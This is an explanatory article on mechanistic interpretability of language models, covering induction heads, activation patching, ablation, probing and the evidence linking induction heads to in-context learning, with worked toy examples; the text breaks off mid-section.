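# Mechanistic explanations of language model behaviour: induction heads and automata shortcuts

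## What is a mechanistic explanation of a language model's behaviour?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Engineers specify how the network learns, but not the procedure it ends up with, which is encoded in millions or billions of learned numbers. A mechanistic explanation recovers some of that procedure by identifying the internal parts that produce a given behaviour and the computation they carry out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with behavioural study, which uses only pairs of inputs and outputs.

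Researchers have studied two cases especially closely in transformers, the network design behind most current language models. One is the induction head, a component that continues a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. The other is the shortcut, a way for a network with few layers to reproduce the result of a long step-by-step computation. Researchers study both with the same few experimental methods.

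Researchers were already extracting simple state machines from neural networks in the early 1990s, but the present line of work began in December 2021 with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analysed simplified transformers of at most two layers and found induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked induction heads through the training of 34 models, some much larger, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Wang and colleagues then traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, fills in the right name after "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". By mid-2024 researchers were applying sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's internal vectors into more interpretable pieces, to models with billions of parameters. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues mapped how such pieces influence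 one another on a single prompt. Much of this work had been automated by 2026, according to Barez and colleagues, but researchers disagree about its purpose. Some want useful interventions soon, even without full understanding, while others insist on a complete causal account. They still have no standard way to evaluate a proposed mechanism.

### One sentence through a small transformer

This example uses the unfinished sentence "She won the Nobel Peace" and a transformer with two layers. It extends a toy circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) made up for teaching in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Real circuits are much messier, and the numbers below are invented.

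The model first splits the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or fragments of words. Suppose that each word here is one token, which gives five positions. A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector: a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a very large one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at its position. Every later component computes something from the residual stream and adds its result back in, so that each layer amounts to

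new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

with the MLP working on the stream after the attention output has gone in. The stream does no processing of its own, and Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel between layers. What one component adds stays there for all later ones, unless some component adds the negative and cancels it.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the last position, "Peace", a head multiplies the residual stream by a learned matrix to get a query. It uses another matrix to compute a key at that position and at every earlier one. The dot products of the query with each key, scaled by a constant, go through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The head also computes a value vector at each position, averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by one more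 matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "Peace". The query and key determine where the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what gets copied. Elhage and colleagues showed that these two halves of a head can be analysed separately. In the toy model, a first-layer head puts nearly all its weight on the preceding token, so it copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace".

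An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to produce a longer list of numbers, called neurons, and applies a nonlinear function to each, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the size of the stream. In the toy model, one neuron in the second layer becomes active only when the stream at the last position contains both "Peace" and the copied "Nobel". Its output raises the score of "Prize".

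After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each by their sum to give probabilities. If "Prize" scores 5, "Corps" 3 and "talks" 2, and the other scores are low enough to ignore, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the next token is in fact "Prize", the loss is −ln 0.84, or 0.17 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A probability of one half for the correct token gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The model predicts the next token at every position in the text, so each position contributes a loss. Training adjusts all the matrices to lower the average loss over a very large amount of text.

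Some predictions don't need any of the model's layers. When a token's embedding passes straight to the unembedding, the result can depend only on that token, not on earlier ones. This direct path can store which tokens often follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which is often followed by "Obama".

### Behaviour, algorithm and components

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing information-processing systems at three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) introduces them with a cash register. The top level describes what the machine does, which is add. The algorithmic level describes how it adds, perhaps digit by digit with a carry, and the implementation level describes the gears or chips that do the adding. The paper then sorts claims about language models in the same way. "The model completes sentences grammatically"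 describes behaviour. "It finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and picks the matching verb" describes an algorithm. Pointing to the neurons that encode singular and plural describes components.

Marr's top level is somewhat broader than behaviour. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as covering the problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be, and places circuits such as induction heads at the level of implementation. Most work on mechanisms needs only a record of which inputs give which outputs at the top level. In the toy model, the behaviour is completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The algorithm fetches the preceding word and looks up the pair, and the components are one head and one neuron. A circuit is a set of such components together with the connections through which they carry out an identifiable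 computation.

A mechanistic explanation has to connect a model's parts to the algorithm they carry out. A list of the attention heads that matter for a task doesn't explain what they compute, and even an elegant algorithm remains a guess until someone finds the parts that implement it.

The connection is necessary because more than one algorithm can often produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and gives a high probability to "sat". It may have stored a statistic from training that "sat" often follows "cat", or it may find the earlier "cat" in the passage and copy the token after it. Both algorithms give the same output for this sentence, but they differ on a repeated sequence of random tokens, because the copying rule works for any pair of tokens and no stored statistic covers a pair that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues used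 repeated random sequences for this reason when they defined induction heads.

That test needs only inputs and outputs. A well-chosen input can often distinguish two algorithms if somebody has thought of both. It is less likely to rule out a third that nobody has considered, and because any test set is finite, algorithms that agree on it may still differ on other inputs. Language models can learn different algorithms for the same task. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements, and found that each model learned one of two algorithms. Which one it learned depended largely on chance.

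### Two measures of in-context learning

Tokens late in a passage are easier to predict than tokens near its start, because more text precedes them. A model can also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In both cases the model's predictions improve without any change to its weights. Researchers call both in-context learning, although they measure the two in quite different ways.

Olsson and colleagues took the loss at the 500th token of a passage, subtracted the loss at the 50th, and averaged the result over many passages. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reversed the subtraction so that a higher number means more improvement, and called it the token-loss difference. They averaged it over 10,000 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. If a model has an average loss of 3.0 nats at token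 50 and 2.6 at token 500, its token-loss difference is 0.4 nats. Since e to the power 0.4 is about 1.5, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50.

Olsson and colleagues call the choice of tokens 50 and 500 somewhat arbitrary and report that other positions lead to the same conclusions. Token 500 is near the 512-token limit of the models in their 2022 work, and by token 50 the language and type of document are usually clear. The measure therefore excludes whatever a model gains from the first 50 tokens.

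The other measurement is few-shot accuracy, the share of queries that the model completes correctly when the prompt first gives several worked examples of the task. For example, the prompt might list countries with their capitals and end with a new country, whose capital the model has to give. Yin and Steinhardt put ten examples in each prompt and tested 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks.

Token-loss difference does not depend on a choice of tasks, but for the same reason it cannot isolate a particular ability. A model's predictions might improve over a long passage because names recur and the subject becomes clear, even if the model never learns a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues assumed that token-loss difference correlates, on average, with performance on particular tasks. But when Yin and Steinhardt disabled selected attention heads, they found that heads with a large effect on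 one measure could have little effect on the other. An explanation of in-context learning therefore has to specify whether it explains token-loss difference or task performance.

### Ablation, patching and probing

Ablation tests whether the model needs a component. The experimenter removes the component's contribution, leaves the rest of the model running, and measures what gets worse. In the toy model, zeroing the output of the first-layer head stops "Nobel" from reaching the position of "Peace", so the neuron stays inactive. If the logit of "Prize" then drops from 5 to 2, its probability falls from 0.84 to 0.21 and the loss rises from 0.17 to 1.55 nats.

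Zero is a questionable replacement because it is not inherently neutral inside a network. A head may add roughly the same vector on every input, and later layers may depend on that constant. Setting the output to zero removes the constant along with the information, and can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, which keeps the constant and removes only what varies between prompts. Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation for this reason and checked that their findings also held under other kinds of ablation. They also compared each result with the ablation of randomly chosen heads. Without that comparison it is hard to tell whether the chosen heads matter more than others, since removing enough heads of any sort will damage a model.

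Ablation removes everything a component contributes, relevant or otherwise. Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal activation with the one from a run on another input, and asks whether the output follows. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the usual procedure in three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its internal activations.
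2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the activation of one component with the saved one from the clean run.

If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information on which the answer depends. To put a number on the movement, take the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in each run. Anything that raises both cities equally cancels out. The normalised logit difference is then

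(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run. The score is (0.5 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.5, so the patch closed half the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean difference. Scores can fall outside this range. A patched difference of 5 would give 1.14, and a patch that pushed the output further towards "Rome" than the corrupted run did would give a negative score. Barez and colleagues add that the score becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ, because the denominator is then close to zero.

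The second prompt determines which components the experiment can find. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks, and both prompts are English sentences about location, so the experiment will not find components that deal only with those shared facts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model represents the language of the text.

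The direction of the patch also matters, because copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they suffice to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the originals. In the Nobel example, suppose the corrupted prompt has random words in place of both "Nobel" and "Peace". Corrupting the embedding of either word, the output of the head or the output of the neuron in the clean run breaks the prediction. In the restoring test, only the neuron's clean output brings back "Prize" by itself. The head's clean output, which carries "Nobel", is not enough because the word in place of "Peace" is still random. An experimenter who ran only the restoring test would therefore miss the head. The breaking test can also miss components, for example when two components can each produce the behaviour alone, in which case it misses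 both.

The same operation can test a whole circuit. The experimenter replaces the activations of everything outside the circuit with corrupted ones and measures how much of the behaviour remains. The circuit is more faithful the closer the result is to the full model's. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

Probing tests whether a piece of information is present in the activations. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict some quantity from activations. The experimenter trains it on activations from one set of texts and tests it on activations from another, keeping the language model fixed. In the toy model, one could train a probe to predict the preceding word from the residual stream at each position. Before the first-layer head acts, the probe should do little better than guessing from the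 current word, but afterwards it should do well.

A probe would score just as well if no later component used the information. Li and colleagues distinguish probing, which shows what information is present in a representation, from patching, which can test whether the model uses that information in its prediction. A powerful enough probe may also compute the answer itself from partial information in the representation. To check for this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it scores nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is little evidence about the model. A low score on the real labels is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that the probe cannot extract. Barez and colleagues accordingly recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses. A successful linear probe identifies a direction in the space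 of activations, and the experimenter can then patch along that direction alone and see whether the output changes.

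## How does an induction head work?

Given the tokens A B C A, an induction head should raise the probability of B. To do so, it has to attend to B's position and copy the token there. The only clue that B is the right token is the A just before it. Elhage and colleagues found that small trained transformers solve this problem with two attention heads in different layers. At each position, a previous-token head in the first layer records which token came just before. The induction head, in the second layer, searches those records for the current token and copies the token at the position where it finds a match.

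### From two matrices to a matching rule

A head has four learned matrices, but they act only in pairs. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i, written as a column of numbers. With W_Q and W_K as the query and key matrices, the dot product of the query at i with the key at j is

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

The scores therefore depend on the product W_Qᵀ W_K, called the query-key matrix or QK, and not on either factor alone. After the softmax they become the attention weights a(i, j). The value and output matrices combine in the same way into the output-value matrix, OV = W_O W_V, and the head adds

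output(i) = sum over j of a(i, j) · OV xⱼ

to the stream at position i.

Before the first layer acts, the stream at position j holds only the embedding of its own token, eⱼ. Suppose the previous-token head puts all its weight on the preceding position. Afterwards the stream is

xⱼ = eⱼ + OV₁ eⱼ₋₁

where OV₁ is the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. The induction head computes its keys from this sum. If its query uses only the current token's embedding, eᵢ, the score splits into two terms:

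score(i, j) = eᵢᵀ QK₂ eⱼ + eᵢᵀ QK₂ OV₁ eⱼ₋₁

The term with eⱼ compares the current token with the token at position j, and it has to be close to zero in an induction head. The term with eⱼ₋₁ compares the current token with the one before position j, and it should be large when the two are the same. The product QK₂ OV₁ therefore has to act as a matching matrix, such as a multiple of the identity. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because the earlier head's output enters the later head through its keys. Heads can also compose through queries or values.

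### The sequence A B C A

Take a vocabulary of three tokens and a residual stream of nine numbers in three blocks. The first block holds the current token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the slot for that token and zeros elsewhere. The second holds the predecessor, and the third holds the prediction, which is the only block that the unembedding reads. OV₁ copies the first block of each position into the second block of the next. QK₂ takes the dot product of the first block at the query position with the second block at the key position and multiplies it by 5. At the final A, this gives:

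| Position | Token | Recorded predecessor | Match score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The weight at position 2 is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3) = 148.4 / 151.4, or about 0.98. In this example, the first record is blank by assumption. In a real model, the head at position 1 could attend only to itself and would record a false match. Elhage and colleagues placed a special start token before the text, and their induction heads attended to it when there was no match.

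OV₂ copies the first block of the attended positions into the third block of position 4, the prediction block, which then holds 0.98 for B, 0.013 for A and 0.007 for C. If these numbers are the logits, B's probability is only about 0.57, but if OV₂ also multiplies by 5, it is about 0.98. So a head can attend to the right position and still have little influence on the prediction.

The match score has to grow with the length of the text. Among 1,000 positions with a single match, a score of 5 gives the match a weight of only 0.13, and restoring the weight to 0.98 requires a score of about 10.8.

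*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for this task, without any MLP layers. In that construction, the first layer needs only relative position and the second needs only to compare content, as in the example.

### How closely trained heads follow the rule

Elhage and colleagues worked out the circuit from the weights of a two-layer model without MLP layers. The circuit's first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the current token and the one two back. They tested whether the second-layer heads had the required matching and copying matrices by examining the matrices' eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue in the copying matrix means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but every induction head in the model had strongly positive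 eigenvalues for both matching and copying.

The positive eigenvalues are good evidence but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy. The argument may also be circular, because the researchers chose these heads for their unusually strong K-composition. They answer that strong composition could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. In a separate test, they gave the model a random sequence repeated three times, and the heads attended where the theory predicted.

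A software bug, discovered later, had affected the original diagram of how the heads compose. The corrected diagram still showed the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the minimal circuit was only part of what those two heads did.

In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured how much the simple rule leaves out. His team trained similar two-layer models, replaced the learned attention scores with idealised ones, and compared the resulting loss with the loss from ablating the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the difference. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65 per cent. Allowing the rule to match two preceding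 tokens, so that A B C … A B leads to C, recovered another 10 per cent. About a quarter of the induction head's attention behaviour, measured by its effect on the loss, remained unexplained even in a very small model.

### Why one layer is not enough

In the sequence A B C A, a head in a one-layer model scores position 2 using only the B stored there and the A at the end. Olsson and colleagues point out that this score cannot depend on the token before B, because no earlier head has written that token into B's position. The head can easily find the earlier A, but copying from there only produces another A. Positional information doesn't help, because the position of the match changes from text to text. When Olsson and colleagues built the missing one-token shift into the keys, a single layer could implement induction.

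According to Elhage and colleagues, one-layer models instead learn mostly a collection of skip-trigrams. In a skip-trigram, a head attends from the current token to an earlier one and adjusts the odds of particular next tokens. Many of these adjustments are a crude form of copying. If "Ralph" has appeared as a single token and the model later reads a separate "R", a head can attend to "Ralph" and predict "alph". But the head relies on a stored association between those tokens, so it cannot do this for an arbitrary pair.

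Skip-trigrams also produce characteristic mistakes, because one matrix determines where a head attends and another determines what it predicts. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

This argument rules out an induction head in a single layer, but a large enough one-layer model might still get the answer in some other way. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved how large it would have to be. They require the model to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. For a sequence of length n, a one-layer transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of precision can do this only if

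h × m × p ≥ a constant × n

for all sufficiently long sequences. The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has k arbitrary bits, Bob has a number between 1 and k, and Bob has to learn the bit with that number from a single message. In general Alice has to send at least k bits, because she does not know which one Bob needs.

Alice's and Bob's information can then be interleaved in one sequence, with Alice's bits in the even positions. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and a zero before each of the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is `0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?`. The correct output at the last position is the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is 0, the bit Bob wants.

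Each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all positions. For each head, Alice can therefore summarise her positions with two items, their average value vector and their total weight (she sends its logarithm). Bob combines these with the contribution from his own positions and completes the computation to get the answer. Alice's message takes h × m × p bits, up to a constant factor. It must contain at least k bits, and the sequence has 2k + 1 tokens, so the bound follows. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer may already have added information about Bob's tokens, which Alice does not know, to the streams at her positions.

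A two-layer model needs only a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension, and precision that grows with the logarithm of n, if the vocabulary has at most n tokens. Sanford and colleagues call the one-layer model exponentially larger in this sense.

The bound alone does not explain why small one-layer models lack the ability. The models of Elhage and colleagues typically had 12 heads per layer, a residual stream of 768 numbers and a context of 2,048 tokens. Even at 16 bits per number, h × m × p is about 147,000, so the theorem is unlikely to rule out a solution at that length. The theorem's model can also use arbitrary functions where real transformers use learned matrices. For models of this size, the better explanation is that a single head cannot match on a token's predecessor and any alternative is difficult to train. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and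 colleagues in which two-layer transformers learned the task but one-layer transformers were hard to train on it.

### Recognising an induction head by its behaviour

Reading a circuit from the weights is much harder in large models with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by what they do on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. The head must meet two criteria:

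- **Prefix matching:** it attends to earlier tokens that came just after an occurrence of the current token, or of the last few tokens.
- **Copying:** its output raises the logit of the token to which it attends.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give an explicit formula for the first criterion, which they call the induction score. The model reads N random tokens and then the same N tokens again. At position i in the second copy, the matching token stands at i − N and its successor at i − N + 1. The score is the average attention weight on that successor:

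induction score = 1/(N − 1) × sum of a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

For A B C A B C, N is 3 and the sum has two terms, the weight from the second A to the first B and the weight from the second B to the first C. If these are 0.98 and 0.90, the score is 0.94. Bajaj and colleagues used an N of 1,000, at which a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.0007.

The score is continuous, so researchers have to choose a threshold above which a head counts as an induction head. Olsson and colleagues describe a clear subset of heads that score far above chance. Bajaj and colleagues studied eight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and report average scores over all heads of between 0.26 and 0.54. They also report that most heads within a model scored about the same. These averages are hard to reconcile with a distinct subset of high-scoring heads.

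Their ranking picked out heads that matter in at least some models. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, repeated one word at the end, and measured the probability of the word that had originally followed it. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, this probability fell from 0.0042 with only the top-scoring head ablated to 0.0002 with the top 100 ablated. Ablating 100 randomly chosen low-scoring heads raised the probability in every model except the base version of Gemma. In Llama, the probability was barely elevated before ablation, and ablating induction heads changed it little.

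The induction score also ignores copying. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that met the prefix-matching criterion but lowered the logit of the token they attended to. A search by induction score alone would count these as induction heads, even though induction heads are expected to raise that logit. Olsson and colleagues mistakenly left the start token out of their copying test, and they note that some heads that match prefixes in real text score too low without one.

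A behavioural test does not show how a head finds the right position. In the two-layer circuit, the induction head depends completely on the previous-token head, yet the previous-token head would score close to zero on the test, and its attention pattern does not show what it is for. The score also describes behaviour on only one artificial kind of text, whereas the weights determine what a head will do on any input. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues could check the scores against the weights, and heads with high scores tended to have the expected matrices. They had no such check for large models, so inferring the two-head mechanism from the behaviour of those models is an extrapolation.

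### Approximate matches

The matching matrix can treat some different tokens as more alike than others. If the final A in the worked example were a different token whose embedding had a dot product of 0.8 with that of A, instead of 1, the score at position 2 would be 4 and the attention weight would still be about 0.95. With a dot product of 0.5, the weight would be 0.80. The head would therefore predict B after a token that had not appeared earlier in the text, provided that the token resembled A. If the text also contained an exact match, that position would get about 2.7 times (a factor of e) as much weight as one with a dot product of 0.8.

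Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads in large models work the same way on more abstract features. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that met both criteria on random tokens and also helped to translate between English, French and German. As the model produced a sentence in one language, the head attended to the counterpart of the next word in an earlier version in another language. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85, but its copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied text literally. The researchers guess that later layers have to process the head's output, which would make sense if the model needs to produce a German word after attending to an English one.

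Another head in the same model handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines in the same category as the current one, and it often skipped lines that shared a word with the current line but not its pattern. Exact matching cannot explain this, because the current line may have no words in common with the earlier lines in its category.

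Olsson and colleagues selected these examples and could not trace the circuits behind them. They suggest that earlier layers may give similar representations to words with similar meanings, and that the induction head applies its usual rule to these. That would explain why the same head can both copy random tokens and translate, but the examples do not establish whether this happens.

Heads can also match on several preceding tokens, which reduces false matches. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two-layer transformers can represent induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens.

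### Matching by position

GPT-2 appears to have a second way of finding the token to copy. Olsson and colleagues call it pointer arithmetic, and it works as follows on A B C A:

1. At position 4, an earlier head attends to the previous A, at position 1.
2. It copies that position's positional embedding, a vector that encodes where a token stands, into the stream at position 4.
3. The induction head's query shifts this embedding forward by one, from position 1 to position 2.
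4. The head attends to position 2 and copies B.

In this circuit, the earlier head feeds the induction head's query instead of its keys, which is called Q-composition. Position 2 needs no record of its predecessor, because position 4 holds the information about where to attend. Both circuits predict B and would get the same induction score. Activation patching could distinguish them, because corrupting the record of A stored at position 2 would break only the key-based circuit.

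Pointer arithmetic works only if the residual stream contains positional information, as it does in GPT-2. The models that Elhage, Olsson and their colleagues trained can't use pointer arithmetic because they add positional information only when a head computes its queries and keys. The same is true of models with rotary attention, a popular method that encodes position by rotating those vectors.

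### When a token has several successors

In the sequence A B A C A, the basic circuit finds two matches for the last A. B and C each get a score of 5 and an attention weight of about 0.495, so the head favours neither. Sanford and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining the most recent match as the correct one. Ordinary text has no such rule, and a word like "the" may be followed by dozens of different words on one page.

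In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested what induction heads do when the same token can have different successors. They put eight random tokens in four different orders and repeated each order eight times in a random arrangement, to make sequences of 256 tokens. A token's successor could depend on the order, so predicting it required identifying the current order. They also built harder sequences in which groups of these orders formed larger repeating units.

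Three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the context alone. Saanum and colleagues identified the models' induction heads in the usual way, with repeated random tokens. Some of these heads, mostly in earlier layers, spread their attention over all the earlier successors of a token. Others, in later layers, which the researchers call adaptive, increasingly attended to successors from the right order as the sequence went on. Zeroing the output of all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance and severely damaged the largest model's, while zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

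To find out where the adaptive heads get their information, the researchers trained linear probes on the output of every attention head to classify whether the current run of tokens was in the same order as the previous run. The probes were more than 90 per cent accurate on new data for several heads, one of which attended to the previous token. When the researchers ablated that head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for the correct ones.

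A previous-token head in a later layer can copy information about more than one token. The position before it may already contain information about the token before that, so the head can also copy information from two tokens back. A chain of such heads can reach further. The induction head can then compare a longer prefix. On this account, its rule never changes, and it appears to learn because a longer text contains more earlier passages for it to match.

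The ablation is stronger evidence for this explanation than the probes are. The probes tested only whether two neighbouring runs had the same order, whereas an induction head has to find a match anywhere in the text. Ablating all the heads with high probe accuracy reduced the accuracy of the predictions and of the induction heads' attention much more than ablating random heads did. However, Saanum and colleagues used zero ablation, so some of this drop may come from giving later layers unusual inputs.

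Another test used a sentence that mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then returns to the Alamo and ends in "San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head in an early layer attended to both about equally. Across 16 such texts, each in two versions with the order of the examples swapped, the adaptive heads again attended more to the right successor. The cue is the Alamo, several words before the final "San", and a model has to connect it with Antonio by meaning or from knowledge it acquired in training. Matching a longer prefix would not be enough, because the words just before the final "San" do not resemble those before either earlier mention.

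## Do induction heads explain why prediction improves over a long context?

An induction head copies what followed an earlier match, so it is bound to help when a text repeats itself. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues made the much broader suggestion that induction heads, including heads that match and copy only approximately, might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. They used "in-context learning" to mean token-loss difference, the fall in average loss from token 50 to token 500 of a passage. They looked at a few tasks as illustrations but did not measure few-shot accuracy.

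"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives six arguments and describes its evidence as preliminary and indirect. The evidence comes from 34 models, each trained once, and from more than 50,000 ablations of single attention heads. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, half of them without MLP layers. Another twelve had the same designs but were trained only on books. Six were full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and the last four came from an experiment with an altered attention mechanism.

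### A sudden change early in training

The researchers saved copies of each model during training and measured every copy's loss on the same 10,000 passages. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference (how much lower the loss is at token 500 than at token 50) was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion and stayed there. At 0.15 nats, a model typically gives the correct token 1.16 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50, compared with about 1.5 times at 0.4 nats. After the change, the loss kept falling beyond about token 50 in a passage, where it had largely levelled off before.

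Induction heads appeared in the same window of training. When the researchers tested each saved copy of the model on repeated random tokens, some heads abruptly began to attend to the matching positions as the token-loss difference rose. One-layer models showed neither change. The training curve also has a visible bump in this window, the only place where the loss did not flatten out steadily.

The models' predictions changed as induction heads would change them. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the phrase "The Dursleys" occurs several times and takes up four tokens. The models became much better at predicting its last token during the window. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A general improvement in language modelling would not produce this mistake. But the researchers offered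 this single passage only as an illustration.

To compare the saved copies more systematically, they listed each copy's losses on 10,000 tokens from different passages. They then plotted the lists in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The plotted path of training turned sharply in the window for every model with more than one layer.

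Olsson and colleagues estimate that over 75 per cent of the final token-loss difference forms in this window, so a model that ends at 0.4 nats would have entered it below 0.1. They caution against crediting all of that change to induction heads, because the timing shows only that it happens as the heads form.

### What else could explain the timing

The two changes may have a common cause. During the window, a model may be learning a general ability to make later layers use what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. That would make possible induction heads and many other mechanisms that need two heads in sequence, any of which could lower the loss late in a passage. Larger models have more heads available, so above some size the other mechanisms could together contribute more than induction heads do. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative explanation.

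The coincidence is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order and so are not independent observations. The versions trained only on books went through the same change, which makes a quirk of the data a less likely cause. The training schedule is harder to rule out as a cause in the small models, because they changed at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens and their learning rate was still rising to its planned level until 1.5 billion.

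For the full-scale models, the timing itself is uncertain. The researchers had 200 saved copies of each small model, about 50 million training tokens apart. They had only 14 or 15 copies of each full-scale model, and the number of training steps doubled from one copy to the next. The four smallest full-scale models were saved at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one copy of each falls between 2.5 and 5 billion, and two changes a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous.

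The token-loss difference can also stay constant while the mechanism behind it changes. Suppose a model's loss at tokens 50 and 500 is 3.4 and 3.0 nats soon after the window, and 2.4 and 2.0 at the end of training. The difference is 0.4 both times, but the model probably has to find harder regularities to produce it at the end of training, because it has already learned the easy ones. Induction heads could therefore account for most of the difference at 5 billion tokens of training and much less of it later. Olsson and colleagues say their case is more solid for the earlier point.

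The same puzzle arises when comparing models of different sizes. After the window, token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, and measuring it at other positions in the text changes this result little. Large models predict better throughout a passage, but they gain most of their advantage over small ones in its first ten tokens, which token-loss difference does not measure. Even if induction heads accounted for all of the token-loss difference, they would not explain why large models make so much better use of a short context.

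Some earlier experiments also give the hypothesis only mixed support. Olsson and colleagues cite work by O'Connor and Andreas in which preserving word order mattered, as expected if models match on preceding words. But in other experiments, removing every word except the nouns could improve the loss. The models in those experiments were retrained on the altered text, so the results do not directly show how a model trained on ordinary text behaves.

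### Making the circuit possible in one layer

A stronger test is to change when induction heads can form and see whether token-loss difference follows. An ordinary one-layer model cannot form them because a head's key at a given position holds no information about the token before. Olsson and colleagues added that information by mixing neighbouring keys, which they called smearing:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

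The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. In the sequence A B C A, a head with s near 0 uses the first A's key at B's position. The last A's query matches that key, but the value still comes from B, so the head copies B without needing a previous-token head.

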